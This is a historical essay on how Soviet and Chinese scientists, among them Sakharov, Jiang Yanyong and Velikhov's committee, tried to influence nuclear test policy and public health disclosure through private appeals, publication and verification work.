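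Soviet officials resisted a treaty that allowed underground tests because, Goodby writes, they expected the Americans and British to be better at underground testing. At times they proposed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, together with a moratorium on underground tests. In his speech of 2 July 1963, Khrushchev dropped the moratorium. Any account of the treaty has to explain why he dropped it then.

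Leo Szilard had heard another reason from Khrushchev himself. Szilard's *Conversation with K on October 5* (1960), written up four days after they met in New York, records Khrushchev saying that the Russians had no interest in underground tests because they could not test large bombs that way and did not intend to develop small ones. If he meant this, he would have seen little use in an exemption for underground tests. But he may have been bargaining, and his designers had other views.

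### Other reasons for Khrushchev to change his mind

Between 1958 and 1963, talks on a complete ban kept failing over inspections. Scientists from both blocs had agreed in 1958 that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and for some time they asked for 20 visits a year. Khrushchev would accept two or three at most. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have found out how weak the Soviet Union was.

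Khrushchev nearly compromised on inspections. On 19 December 1962 he wrote to Kennedy offering two or three, believing that an American negotiator had privately called three acceptable. Kennedy did not think the Senate would ratify a treaty with so few, and talks in New York collapsed in January. Goodby says that Khrushchev's scientists had been urging him to engage with the West, and that he had done so at some risk to his standing with the military and the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee. He felt cheated. The scientists' advice had thus already influenced him once, on the complete ban, and the result had embarrassed him. On 15 July 1963 he refused even a single inspection. According to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, he compared American assurances about spying to a cat promising to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon.

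The deadlock explains the treaty's form well, since a ban that exempted underground tests was the only kind that needed no inspectors. It explains the timing less well, because the same deadlock existed in 1961 and 1962, when Khrushchev turned the partial ban down.

The Cuban missile crisis fits the date better, and Goodby writes that it is generally thought to be the main reason for Khrushchev's renewed interest in a ban. Khrushchev's letter on inspections came less than two months after the crisis ended, but it offered concessions towards a complete ban. Burr and Montford say that he kept rejecting a limited ban out of hand until the late spring of 1963, more than six months after the crisis. The crisis probably made him want an agreement with Kennedy, but something else must have led him to accept a limited ban.

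Kennedy's diplomacy may partly explain why Khrushchev offered a partial test ban. In April Kennedy and Macmillan proposed sending special envoys to Moscow, and Khrushchev accepted on 8 May. On 10 June Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as others refrained. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. He offered the partial ban three weeks after the speech.

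The effect of the quarrel with China is harder to judge. China was working on its own bomb and opposed the treaty. Averell Harriman, who led the American delegation, thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate the Chinese as "the only nation refusing to cooperate". Khrushchev scheduled the test-ban talks to follow his meetings with a Chinese delegation. Once he had given up on good relations with Beijing, he had less to lose by signing a treaty with the West. But Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's chief adviser on Soviet affairs, had concluded in March that the quarrel would preoccupy Khrushchev too much for him to think seriously about a test ban. When Harriman hinted in Moscow that the United States and the Soviet Union might act together against the Chinese bomb, Khrushchev showed no interest.

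Foreign protest had been building since 1954, when fallout from an American test reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Khrushchev answered the philosopher Bertrand Russell's protest at the renewed Soviet tests in a long letter of about October 1961, which the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 65332* summarises. He defended the tests and blamed NATO's military preparations. Protest alone did not stop him, and in October 1961 the Soviet Union set off the largest nuclear explosion in history. Protest had more influence in the West, where Macmillan faced voters who favoured a ban and Kennedy cared about America's reputation abroad. It may also have made a treaty limited to fallout worth having, since the public would count it as a success.

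By 1963 the Soviet Union may also have had less need for atmospheric tests. The two superpowers exploded more than 200 devices in 1961 and 1962. If Khrushchev objected to testing only underground because he needed to try out large bombs, he had less reason to object once he had tried them. No statement of Khrushchev's confirms that he reasoned this way, and on 24 April 1963 Thompson suspected that Khrushchev had just approved more tests. If the explanation is right, Sakharov helped bring about the treaty by building the bombs he didn't want tested.

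### What the memorandum could have added

Adamsky's memorandum could have made a difference only if it reached Khrushchev, or someone who advised him, before 2 July 1963. Its influence is most plausible if it arrived after the failure in New York, so spring 1963 fits well. Sakharov's date of 1962 fits less well, because the Soviet Union rejected the Western draft of the same idea that August, and a proposal that had gone unused for a year is unlikely to be what changed Khrushchev's mind.

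To have changed Soviet policy, the proposal must also have offered Khrushchev something that the Western drafts had not. Adamsky's argument that Moscow should take the initiative meets that condition, because Khrushchev could then present the ban as his own. Who made the proposal may have mattered more. If the worry was that the Americans would gain from underground testing, an American assurance was worthless, but a proposal from the theorists who designed Soviet warheads implied that they could manage under the new rules. Reassuring Khrushchev in this way would have been the best use Sakharov ever made of his position, but this explanation is inferred from who the men were, and Adamsky's account of his motives concerns fallout.

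The last condition is that Khrushchev would not have made the offer anyway. Let *a* be the probability that he would have made it by July with the memorandum, and *b* the probability without it. If the memorandum could only have helped, the chance that his offer depended on it is

(*a* − *b*) / *a*.

With *a* at 0.6, the result is 17 per cent if *b* is 0.5 and 83 per cent if *b* is 0.1. (The numbers are only illustrations.) Most of the disagreement about Sakharov's influence is about *b*. Cuba, the failed inspection talks and the envoys are all reasons to raise it. But Thompson knew about all three when he advised in late April that Khrushchev would not move on the test ban for now, which is a reason to lower it. The memorandum and Kennedy's speech are both possible explanations for the change between April and July.

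Even without the memorandum, Harriman would have arrived in Moscow on 15 July with the limited draft available. Khrushchev might well have accepted it then, in which case the physicists advanced the treaty by two weeks. But a longer delay could have been serious. Goodby thought that without his own agency's pressure the key decisions would probably have slipped to Kennedy's second term, which Kennedy did not live to see. Sakharov had estimated that atmospheric testing caused about 10,000 victims per megaton. If there was one chance in ten that the memorandum prevented 20 megatons of further tests, his estimate implies an expected 20,000 fewer victims. So someone who doubts the memorandum's influence can still think it was well worth writing.

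Several accounts of the treaty leave out the Soviet physicists. Burr and Montford explain the breakthrough by secret messages between the leaders and by Kennedy's speech, while Kimball and Boese explain it by the aftermath of the Cuban missile crisis and the dispute over inspections. Mastny (2008), in *The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty*, examines relations between the blocs and asks whether the treaty was a missed opportunity for détente. Pietrobon (2016), in *The role of Norman Cousins and Track II diplomacy in the breakthrough*, focuses on an American magazine editor who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. In both studies the decisive contacts are between governments or their go-betweens, and a memorandum from Sarov is at most a supporting detail. Burr and Montford's omission is weak evidence by itself against the physicists' influence, because they were introducing American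 documents, and Americans could not see inside the Soviet weapons programme.

### Evangelista's paradox of state strength

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has the best-known theory of how such advice could matter in a dictatorship. He argued that in a centralised state, a new idea has very few ways to reach policymakers because the top leadership controls access and independent groups cannot lobby. But once the leader accepts the idea, hardly anyone can block it. In an open political system, anyone can campaign for an idea, but many people can obstruct it. His main evidence was the late Soviet Union. Evangelista (1995) wrote in *The Paradox of State Strength* that after 1989, supporters of disarmament found it easier to promote their policies but harder to get them implemented.

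The theory is about networks that cross borders, such as the Pugwash conferences, while Sakharov and Adamsky worked inside the Soviet programme. But the idea of a partial ban had come from abroad, so the case is still a fair test of the theory.

It was certainly hard to get a proposal into the Soviet policy process. Evangelista found papers in the Central Committee's archive that show how officials handled one from abroad. On 5 January 1960 Joseph Rotblat wrote to Alexander Topchiev of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, suggesting a Pugwash meeting in Geneva to help settle technical disputes in the test-ban talks. Three weeks later the Academy's president asked the Central Committee for permission to send a delegation, and the Party's Secretariat took up the question on 23 February. A few scientists thus had to wait at least seven weeks, for a decision made nearly at the top of the state, to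 learn whether they could attend a meeting. Sakharov's three refusals are further evidence, since one man could turn him down and he had no one else to ask.

Once Khrushchev had made up his mind, the treaty followed quickly. He offered the ban on 2 July, negotiators finished the text on 25 July, and ministers signed it on 5 August. Kennedy needed the approval of the Senate, which voted for the treaty by 80 to 19 in September. To win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, he promised a large programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories.

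The theory therefore describes the Soviet side of 1963 well, but it does not show that the scientists changed Khrushchev's mind. The state would have moved just as fast if Kennedy's speech had persuaded him. Evangelista allows for this by comparing cases with and without transnational networks, and with and without "windows of opportunity". His book on the whole period, *Unarmed Forces*, traces Khrushchev's changing view of the test ban in detail and weighs the scientists' influence against rival explanations. Abrams (2001), reviewing the book, found the case for these networks strong, but endorsed only the claim that they produced Soviet positions "at least in part".

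The events of September 1962 fit this theory less well. Sakharov reached Khrushchev by telephone, which should have been the hard part, but the call failed because a minister moved the test up by several hours. A powerful subordinate could still obstruct by acting before the leader did. A leader who can adopt good advice within a month can also abandon it quickly, which matters to anyone who hopes to influence such a state. Khrushchev told his scientists on 10 July 1961 that testing would resume, and the first bomb went off on 1 September.

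### Advice to test faster

Scientists with access to the leadership can also use it to argue for more testing. In the spring of 1986 Deng Jiaxian and Yu Min, two of China's leading nuclear weapons designers, sent the Chinese leadership a proposal to speed up nuclear testing. Mikhail Gorbachev had declared a halt to Soviet tests the year before, and a comprehensive ban looked possible. Deng and Yu reasoned that the Americans and Russians could accept a ban because their designs were close to the theoretical limit and they could increasingly replace tests with computer simulation. They argued that China had not reached that point and that an early ban would leave its programme unfinished.

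Deng was dying of cancer and had worked on the proposal from his hospital bed. He died that July. The leadership accepted the advice, and China tested until July 1996, then signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September. Chinese biographical accounts credit the two men with gaining the programme ten years. That credit should be treated as cautiously as the credit given to Sakharov, because China might have kept testing without their letter.

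Sakharov had made a very similar technical point to Kurchatov in 1958, proposing that computers and partial experiments replace some tests. He saw this as a reason to stop testing early, while Deng and Yu saw it as a reason to hurry before the chance was gone. All three were trusted designers who privately warned their leaders about the future of testing, and using private channels did not in itself favour restraint. Americans also used their access both ways. Edward Teller pressed for more tests, while Herbert York described a life spent "on the one hand making weapons, and on the other talking peace", as he said in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Herbert York* (1988).

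A private channel might even favour people who want more weapons. Deng and Yu were offering their leaders a stronger arsenal, which the leaders already wanted. Sakharov had to ask his leaders to give something up, and if he succeeded, it was only when his proposal let them keep testing underground.

### What the Americans could see

Under President Carter, York led the American delegation at talks on a complete nuclear test ban. He wrote that in the years before the 1963 treaty, "we had no idea who Sakharov was or what he was doing". He believed that he and his colleagues would have done a much better job if they had known, and he blamed Soviet secrecy for their ignorance.

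Foreign readers who saw Sakharov's name on his 1958 article could not have known from it that he worked on the hydrogen bomb, or connected the article with his note to Khrushchev or his telephone call to Ashkhabad. He could not tell even his father, who was also a physicist, that he was trying to stop the tests. Because of his secret work, the leadership also barred him from the Pugwash conferences, so the foreign scientists who most wanted to hear from a Soviet weapons designer did not meet him there.

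Szilard raised this problem with Khrushchev in 1960. He said he was worried that his existing contacts would not lead him to the scientists who really advised the Soviet government, and he asked how to reach them. Khrushchev replied that Topchiev, the Academy official who handled foreign invitations, would arrange all the contacts he might want. Topchiev would thus also choose which Soviet scientists foreigners met.

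In the opening of his article, York does not say what a better job would have involved. If the Americans had known that Soviet designers were arguing for a partial ban, they might have pressed the idea harder in the spring of 1963, when Thompson thought Khrushchev immovable. But many of their difficulties were at home, with the Joint Chiefs and the Senate, and news from Sarov would not have removed those. Khrushchev also thought that Western scientists who favoured inspections were trying to get spies into his country, so a Soviet physicist whom Americans praised by name would soon have lost his access to ministers.

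Carl Kaysen, a member of Harriman's delegation, told Kimball and Boese that after arriving in Moscow in July 1963, the Americans telephoned the Soviet geophysicists they knew, who were experts on underground tests. None of them answered, and the delegation took this as a sign that Khrushchev had already ruled out a complete test ban.

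## What happens when the state refuses to listen?

Sakharov lost nearly every argument he had with the Soviet leadership about nuclear tests, yet in 1963 he still had his post, his privileges and his access to ministers. Other Soviet scientists had fared much worse. The secret police arrested the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in 1943. Two letters Sakharov signed in the 1950s help explain why the state treated him and his fellow physicists differently.

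### Two secret letters

In June 1952 the Soviet navy's newspaper published "Against Reactionary Einsteinism in Physics", in which the philosopher Alexander Maximov accused Einstein of actively struggling against materialism, the official philosophy. Physicists had reason to be afraid, because Lysenko had defeated the geneticists at a session of the agricultural academy in August 1948, and the authorities had then told biologists to follow his theory.

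In their letter to Beria that December, the eleven physicists called Maximov's article ignorant and anti-scientific, but they based their appeal on their usefulness to the bomb project. Beria could see that purging Einstein's followers would remove his own designers. According to sakharov.space, the physicists fought entirely in secret.

Vizgin (1999), in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*, argued that physicists used their weapons work as a shield throughout the 1940s and 1950s, and that this saved physics from the fate of biology. The letter to Beria fits his argument, but its effect is hard to measure because Stalin died three months later and the pressure on scientists eased in any case.

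The October 1955 letter against Lysenko was a much larger effort. Chemists, mathematicians and leading physicists from the bomb project signed it alongside biologists. They compared Lysenko's hold on biology with the recent attack on physics. Only the Party's top leaders read the letter. Scientists sent Soviet leaders enough private appeals like this about biology and farming in the 1950s for Rychkov (2021) to study them in *«К Вам одному я и обращаюсь со своей болью»* ("It is to you alone that I turn with my pain").

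Khrushchev punished none of the signatories, but they waited a long time for a result. According to *Against Lysenkoites' Hegemony*, a history of a genetics institute in Siberia, Lysenko's followers dominated Soviet biology until 1965, the year after Khrushchev, Lysenko's patron, fell from power. Ptushenko credits leading mathematicians, physicists and chemists with a major part in the eventual revival of genetics. Some of their efforts were more open than the letter. In 1964 Sakharov spoke against one of Lysenko's allies who was standing for election to the Academy. *Quantum Cosmology and Personal Responsibility*, part of the American Institute of Physics exhibit on Sakharov, lists this revolt among the final events that made the Party change its mind.

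### What protected the signatories

The Soviet state knew it needed its physicists. In 1948 a security police general invited Sakharov to join the Party. He refused, telling the general that he condemned the mass arrests of innocent people and the brutal treatment of the peasants. He suffered no consequences because he was too important to the bomb project. Geneticists had no such protection, since Lysenko was promising Stalin better harvests without them. But being useful did not always save a scientist's career. The physicist Pyotr Kapitza complained to Stalin about Beria in 1945 and lost his institute the next year, though he stayed out of prison.

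The signatories also had a patron in Kurchatov, who was responsible for building the bomb and could therefore vouch for them. A patron can lose standing by vouching for others, as Kurchatov did over the test proposals of 1958. After Kurchatov died in 1960, Sakharov had no one to replace him.

Each signatory of a letter faces less risk when more people sign it. If a leader punishes three signatories at random as an example, each person's risk is 27 per cent on a letter with 11 names and 1 per cent on a letter with 297. In practice the organisers run a higher risk than the rest. But a large number of signatures can also alarm a dictator, because it shows that people have been organising. The collective nature of the 1955 letter outraged Khrushchev.

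Finally, the signatories kept quiet in public. A leader can ignore a private letter, or give way to it, without the public knowing.

Both letters had all of these protections, so neither shows which one mattered most. Sakharov's later appeals are more informative, because he gradually lost the protections and the authorities' responses became harsher.

### Sakharov's appeals to Brezhnev

Leonid Brezhnev replaced Khrushchev as Party leader in 1964. sakharov.space's *Chapter 4. The Turning Point* describes a series of appeals that Sakharov made to him and to other leaders:

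| Date | Appeal | Who made it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1966 | Letter against rehabilitating Stalin | 25 leading scientists and cultural figures | No reply, but nobody openly proposed rehabilitation at the Party congress |
| September 1966 | Petition and telegram against a new law on "defaming" the Soviet system | A group, then Sakharov alone | No reply; the law came in that month |
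| February 1967 | Letter asking for the release of four arrested dissidents | Sakharov alone | He lost one of his posts and half his salary |
| 1967 | Telephone call about pollution of Lake Baikal | Sakharov, for a committee under Party control | Brezhnev avoided the subject |
| March 1970 | Memorandum calling for gradual democratisation | Sakharov, a fellow physicist and a historian | No reply; the KGB bugged his flat |

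The letter of February 1967 was as private as those of the 1950s. Sakharov did not circulate it or show it to foreign reporters. But he signed it alone, he no longer had a patron, and he was defending people whom the KGB had arrested. Yefim Slavsky, still the minister in charge of nuclear weapons, told a meeting of physicists that Sakharov was a good scientist but "muddleheaded" as a politician. Even so, Sakharov remained deputy scientific director of the Installation.

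Later that year he tried again on a subject he knew as well as anyone in the country. The United States had proposed that both sides stop building defences against ballistic missiles, and Sakharov advised the leadership in a secret memorandum to accept. He reasoned that neither superpower dared attack because the other could destroy it in reply. If one side built a defence, the other would build more missiles to get through it, and a new race in both missiles and defences would make nuclear war more likely.

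Sakharov also wrote an article on missile defence and proposed publishing it in the Soviet press. He hoped that Western scientists would use it against their own "hawks", as he believed they had done before the 1963 treaty. The leadership called it "unsuitable for publication". In 1958 Khrushchev had approved an article by Sakharov because it embarrassed the Americans, but this one supported an American proposal.

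The Soviet Union and the United States signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972. Sakharov may have been right five years earlier, but he had lost his access long before the signing, and the leadership had other reasons to sign, including the cost of a new arms race.

### The essay of 1968

Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* records that early in 1968 a friend suggested Sakharov write about the role of intellectuals in world affairs. He wrote *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence, and Intellectual Freedom*, which began with the danger of nuclear war and the problem of missile defence. In it he also demanded free speech and a full account of Stalin's crimes, and argued that the capitalist and socialist systems should gradually converge.

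Sakharov did not try to hide the essay. According to the Sakharov Foundation's *Fifty seven years ago*, his secretary at the weapons site typed it, and he read parts of it to Yuli Khariton, the site's scientific director, who was petrified. In April he released it into samizdat, the typescripts that Soviet readers copied and passed on. The KGB had a copy by the end of May. Its chairman, Yuri Andropov, worried most that the essay would reach the West and sent Khariton to persuade Sakharov to withdraw it. Sakharov refused and sent a copy to Brezhnev.

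It was too late to stop the essay because Andrei Amalrik, a dissident historian, had already given it to Karel van het Reve, the Moscow correspondent of the Dutch newspaper *Het Parool*. According to van Voren and Ostrovsky's *Smuggling Samizdat*, a traveller carried out the first half of van het Reve's translation, which appeared on 6 July. Van het Reve then spent several hours reading the second half to Amsterdam over the telephone, which he could apparently do because the KGB had no censor who understood Dutch. He had also given a copy to Ray Anderson of *The New York Times*, but Anderson's editor thought it was a fake. The paper printed only a summary on 11 July, then the full text on 22 July (21 July by van Voren and Ostrovsky's account).

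Slavsky offered Sakharov a way out if he declared that the foreign publication had happened without his permission and did not reflect his views. Sakharov had not arranged the publication, so he could have made the first claim with some honesty, but the views were his, and he refused. In August the authorities took away his access to secret work, and he never worked on weapons again.

Sakharov had published abroad without leaking. His essay gave foreigners his opinions about missile defence, censorship and Stalin, but no information about Soviet warheads. He kept his secrecy pledges for the rest of his life, and he wrote very little about his classified work even in his memoirs. Because the authorities had tried to suppress the essay, it was open rather than internal dissent, like the microbiologist's article in a foreign magazine.

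More than 18 million copies of Sakharov's essay appeared in 1968 and 1969. Western readers learned from it that one of the leading Soviet weapons scientists wanted democracy and disarmament, but not what the Installation was building. The doubts in New York also show how hard it was to judge even an opinion from a secret world, because the editor could not easily check that a man named Sakharov held the position Anderson described or had written the essay.

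### Exile in Gorky

Sakharov moved to a physics institute in Moscow and began defending political prisoners. Clemens, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), says he appealed on behalf of more than 200 of them. Sakharov also held press conferences for foreign reporters. These were external reporting, but they concerned arrests and trials, and he still disclosed nothing about weapons.

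Sakharov's old protections were now weak. When he and two others wrote the memorandum of 1970, none of the major scientists who had signed earlier collective letters would sign it. Signing had become more dangerous after Soviet tanks crushed the reform movement in Czechoslovakia in August 1968. Foreign attention partly filled the gap. According to AIP's *Andrei Sakharov From Exile*, a forceful letter from the president of the American National Academy of Sciences to his Soviet counterpart helped end a press campaign against Sakharov in 1973. The KGB kept asking the leadership what to do with him, and one of its reports listed in the Stalin Digital Archive is called "Proposals on how to handle Sakharov".

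Then Sakharov protested publicly against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. On 22 January 1980 the police seized him in the street and took him to the prosecutor's office, where an official told him that he had lost his awards and must leave Moscow. AIP's *Exile in Gorky 1980-1986* says that the Politburo "did not dare to arrest him". According to Time, the official said he was being sent to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, to end his contacts with them. The Soviet leaders wanted to stop foreigners from hearing from him, not to protect weapons secrets, which he had not been giving away.

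The leaders had planned Sakharov's exile for some time. *Sakharov in exile, January-April 1980* (Chronicle of Current Events, 2023), a translation from the dissidents' underground journal, notes that the decree stripping him of his awards was dated 8 January and that its number showed it was meant for the official gazette of 16 January. It appeared only on the 30th. Sakharov would not return the medals, and wrote in *Statement of January 27, 1980* (Sakharov, 1980) that he believed he had received them for good reason.

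When the Chronicle of Current Events asked Sakharov whether he would go on speaking out from Gorky, he said he did not recognise the restrictions. He was counting on "people of integrity", including politicians and scientists abroad, to defend him, but their help had limited effect. A 17-day hunger strike in 1981, with worldwide support, won his stepson's fiancée permission to emigrate. But in 1984 a court sentenced his wife, Elena Bonner, to exile in Gorky as well, and he lost his main link with Moscow. During a later hunger strike, hospital staff force-fed him, and his weight fell from about 175 pounds to 138.

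In the autumn of 1986 Sakharov wrote to the authorities asking them to end the couple's isolation. He offered to make no more public statements, apart from exceptional cases when he could not remain silent. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power the year before, let them return to Moscow that December.

### What Pravda left out

Two months later Sakharov spoke, with official permission, at an international disarmament forum in Moscow. The issue was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles from space. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev had discussed halving their strategic weapons, but Gorbachev would not sign any missile agreement unless Reagan accepted limits on SDI. People called this linkage the "package".

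In the text he later gave to Time, Sakharov criticized both SDI and the Soviet package, which tied missile cuts to limits on SDI. He called SDI a "Maginot line in space", after the French fortifications that the Germans went around in 1940, because an enemy could destroy its stations or overwhelm them with decoys and extra warheads. For the same reason, he argued, the Soviet Union did not need the package. He thought the Americans would probably not deploy SDI if disarmament had begun. If they did, the Soviet Union could stop its cuts, build mobile missiles that were harder to hit, and develop anti-satellite weapons. He therefore wanted Soviet leaders to agree to cut missiles at once and leave SDI for later.

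*Pravda*, the Party newspaper, accurately reported that Sakharov had "noted the unsoundness of the position of SDI proponents" and said that SDI was impeding negotiations. But it left out his case against the package, where he disagreed with his own government. Anyone who read only *Pravda* would have thought he supported the Soviet position. Western radio stations also reported his speeches incompletely, which was another reason he published them in full.

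Sakharov had expected the authorities to use him for propaganda, but decided that speaking in public after years of silence was worth it. His speaking out may have influenced Gorbachev, who at the end of February dropped the link between SDI and a treaty on medium-range missiles. The two countries signed the treaty in December. Time noted at the time that Gorbachev was moving towards Sakharov's position. But two prominent Soviet experts had argued against Sakharov at the forum, and Gorbachev had his own economic and diplomatic reasons for wanting an agreement.

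### Jiang Yanyong and the hidden SARS cases

On 3 April 2003 China's health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told a press conference that SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, had infected 12 people in Beijing and killed three. Jiang Yanyong, a 71-year-old retired surgeon at the army's No. 301 Hospital in Beijing, knew from colleagues that the figures were false. The next day he emailed a signed letter to China's state broadcaster and to Phoenix, a Hong Kong television company. He wrote that another army hospital had admitted about 60 SARS patients, at least six of whom had died. He added that in March the health ministry had told hospital heads about SARS in Beijing and ordered them to keep quiet during the annual session of parliament.

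Neither broadcaster used the letter. A copy reached foreign reporters, Jiang spoke to them, and on 8 April Time published his account on its website. Inspectors from the World Health Organization then gained access to army hospitals, and on 16 April they estimated that Beijing had 100 to 200 cases, when the official figure was 37. On 20 April the government raised its figure to 339, and the Party dismissed Zhang and the mayor of Beijing, Meng Xuenong.

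Jiang emailed his letter to media that his government controlled or tolerated, and he may have thought of it as a complaint to the authorities. But Chinese rules treated outbreaks as state secrets until the health ministry announced them, so the email was already a leak by the definitions used here. When he spoke to Time, he was also reporting externally. He had named a hospital and given a number of patients, which inspectors could check.

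The cover-up might have collapsed anyway, because the World Health Organization already suspected that China was hiding cases and hospital staff all over Beijing were seeing the patients. Jiang probably brought the admission forward by some weeks, which mattered a great deal in an epidemic that can double in size within a week or two.

For a time Jiang was a popular hero in China, although his superiors told him to stop talking to reporters. In February 2004 he wrote to the leaders of the parliament, asking the Party to admit that it had been wrong to crush the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, when he had operated on the wounded. The letter contained nothing its recipients did not already know, but it soon reached the foreign press. On 1 June the army detained Jiang and his wife. It held him for about seven weeks and then confined him to his home for months. The authorities later stopped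 him from travelling abroad to collect a human rights award. He died in March 2023, aged 91.

Jiang was punished less for leaking the SARS figures in 2003 than for writing to China's leaders in 2004. After the leak, the leadership could blame a minister and a mayor, and it needed the public to believe the new figures. In the letter, Jiang accused the Party itself of a crime.

Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, showed little intention of challenging the state. On 30 December 2019 he warned former classmates in a private chat group that seven people from a local market had an illness like SARS, and asked them not to pass it on. Screenshots spread, and on 3 January the police made him sign a reprimand for spreading false statements. He caught the new coronavirus, told reporters how the police had treated him, and died on 7 February 2020. His death caused widespread public anger. In March the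 police withdrew the reprimand and apologised to his family.

After SARS and Jiang's letter, China built a reporting system that let hospitals notify the national authorities of dangerous infections directly. In Wuhan, hospitals at first deferred to local officials instead of using it, and doctors still needed local permission to report infections.

### From an ignored objection to a report

Jiang's objection became an external report in four days, while Soviet dissidents took much longer to turn to an outside body. In May 1969, fifteen of them founded the Soviet Union's first open human rights group and wrote to the United Nations, explaining that they had protested to the highest Soviet offices for years without receiving a single answer. In both cases, the state could have kept the complaint internal by responding to it.

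A scientist whom the state ignores does not always turn to an audience abroad, and one who does may not reveal anything useful to inspectors. Khrushchev first refused Sakharov's advice in 1958, and Sakharov's essay came out abroad ten years later. It was about intellectual freedom, so it would not have helped a foreign government that relied on frustrated insiders to expose the weapons programme.

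The difference is most likely due to whether publication could help solve the problem. Doctors and health officials needed the true number of SARS cases to contain the disease, so publishing the figures helped directly. Publishing bomb designs would have made the world more dangerous without stopping any tests. Sakharov had also joined the project believing that the Soviet Union should break the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. He disagreed with his government about how many bombs to test, but he did not want the United States to gain from the disagreement. A scientist who learns of a secret treaty violation would be closer to Jiang's position, since exposing the violation could end it, but would also have to overcome loyalties like Sakharov's.

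These few cases probably overstate how often scientists go to the press after their dissent fails. Scientists who gave up when their letters went unanswered are much harder to find in the record than Jiang or Sakharov. The 297 scientists of 1955 had good reason to be angry about the next ten years of Soviet biology, but most of them did not go to the foreign press.

A scientist with a large enough reputation can also threaten publicity while still appealing to the authorities. Officials held up an account of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster by the nuclear engineer Grigory Medvedev. Sakharov wrote a letter urging its publication in the literary monthly *Novy Mir*, and complained that those responsible for the catastrophe were now the censors. He added that he could no longer keep silent about Medvedev's work before the "global community" and would act to make it widely known. *Novy Mir* published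 the account in 1989.

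## What could outsiders learn from Soviet scientists about hidden weapons work?

Foreigners could learn what Sakharov thought from his essays, but could not use them to check what the Soviet Union was doing. In the 1980s another group of Soviet physicists made some checks possible without disclosing secrets on their own authority. They persuaded their leaders to let Americans bring instruments to a nuclear test site, cameras to a disputed radar and radiation detectors to a warship carrying a nuclear missile. In the same decade Soviet biologists were secretly developing weapons that a treaty banned, and Soviet medical officials toured the United States giving a false account of an accident in that programme.

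### Velikhov's committee

Evgeny Velikhov was a fusion physicist and a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In the spring of 1983, soon after President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, Velikhov organised the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat, made up mostly of senior Academy members. Von Hippel writes in *Arms Control Physics* (1989) that Velikhov wanted to resume a discussion from the 1960s, when American scientists had helped convince Soviet ones that missile defence would only speed up the arms race. This time, Soviet scientists would try to convince the American government, with American colleagues as go-betweens.

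Velikhov's committee wrote an open letter to American scientists, and only the Federation of American Scientists, a small group that von Hippel chaired, replied directly. The federation sent a delegation to Moscow that November, worried that its hosts would use the visit for propaganda. The worry was reasonable, since the committee was an official body criticising an American programme that the Soviet government also opposed. Americans could learn almost nothing about Soviet weapons from that criticism. In 1986 the committee's members published a book arguing that cheap countermeasures could defeat defences in space. Any physicist could check its calculations, which used descriptions of the weapons from American magazines, so it hardly mattered whether the writers were sincere.

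The scientists gave better evidence that they were honest, and not just repeating the official line, when they contradicted their leader. In December 1987 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union could detect nuclear weapons on ships without going aboard. According to Von Hippel and Kurokawa (2019), in *Citizen Scientist*, the idea came from the director of an Academy institute, and Velikhov passed it to Gorbachev without checking it. Two months later the committee's physicists brought a paper to a joint workshop in Florida that found no technical basis for the claim. Soviet scientists also asked that the American editors of a new joint journal, *Science & Global Security*, have a veto over Soviet articles, in case officials pressed them to submit propaganda.

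But an honest person may not know the facts. Von Hippel used to bring Soviet diplomats copies of *Soviet Military Power*, the Pentagon's illustrated annual on Soviet weapons. One diplomat exclaimed that their own defence ministry would not let them have this kind of information.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

When Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, officials in Washington suggested that his military might be cheating with small explosions at its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. That autumn, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov told von Hippel that an outside group might be able to come and check.

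Von Hippel found three candidates. A group of parliamentarians could not take part unless the United States joined the moratorium, and the Reagan administration would not let the US Geological Survey participate. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group whose physicist Thomas Cochran had been working on a similar plan. On 28 May 1986 the NRDC and the Soviet Academy agreed to set up three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. According to the NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the main aim was to demonstrate that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July.

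A monitoring station has to tell a small explosion from a small earthquake. An explosion pushes the rock outwards on all sides in a fraction of a second, which produces strong compression waves and relatively weak sideways, or shear, waves. In an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault, and the shear waves are stronger. The difference is clearest at high frequencies, but these fade fastest as the waves travel. After a distance R, a wave of frequency f keeps roughly the fraction

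exp(−πfR / Qv)

of its strength, apart from the weakening that comes from spreading out. Here v is the wave's speed and Q measures how well the rock carries vibration. Take Q as 1,000 and v as 8 kilometres a second, which are round numbers for hard rock. A wave of 20 cycles a second then keeps about a fifth of its strength after 200 kilometres, and less than a millionth after 2,000. Stations near the site could therefore use signals that would never reach a foreign country.

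A cheat might also try to hide a bomb test by setting it off during a large earthquake. In July 1986 von Hippel explained to Gorbachev why this was risky, using a recording from a Norwegian array of seismometers on 14 September 1979. In the band from 1.2 to 3.2 cycles a second, the recording showed only a distant earthquake in the Aleutian Islands. Between 3.2 and 5.2 cycles a second, where the earthquake was much weaker, it showed a sharp spike from a Soviet test of half a kiloton, about 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

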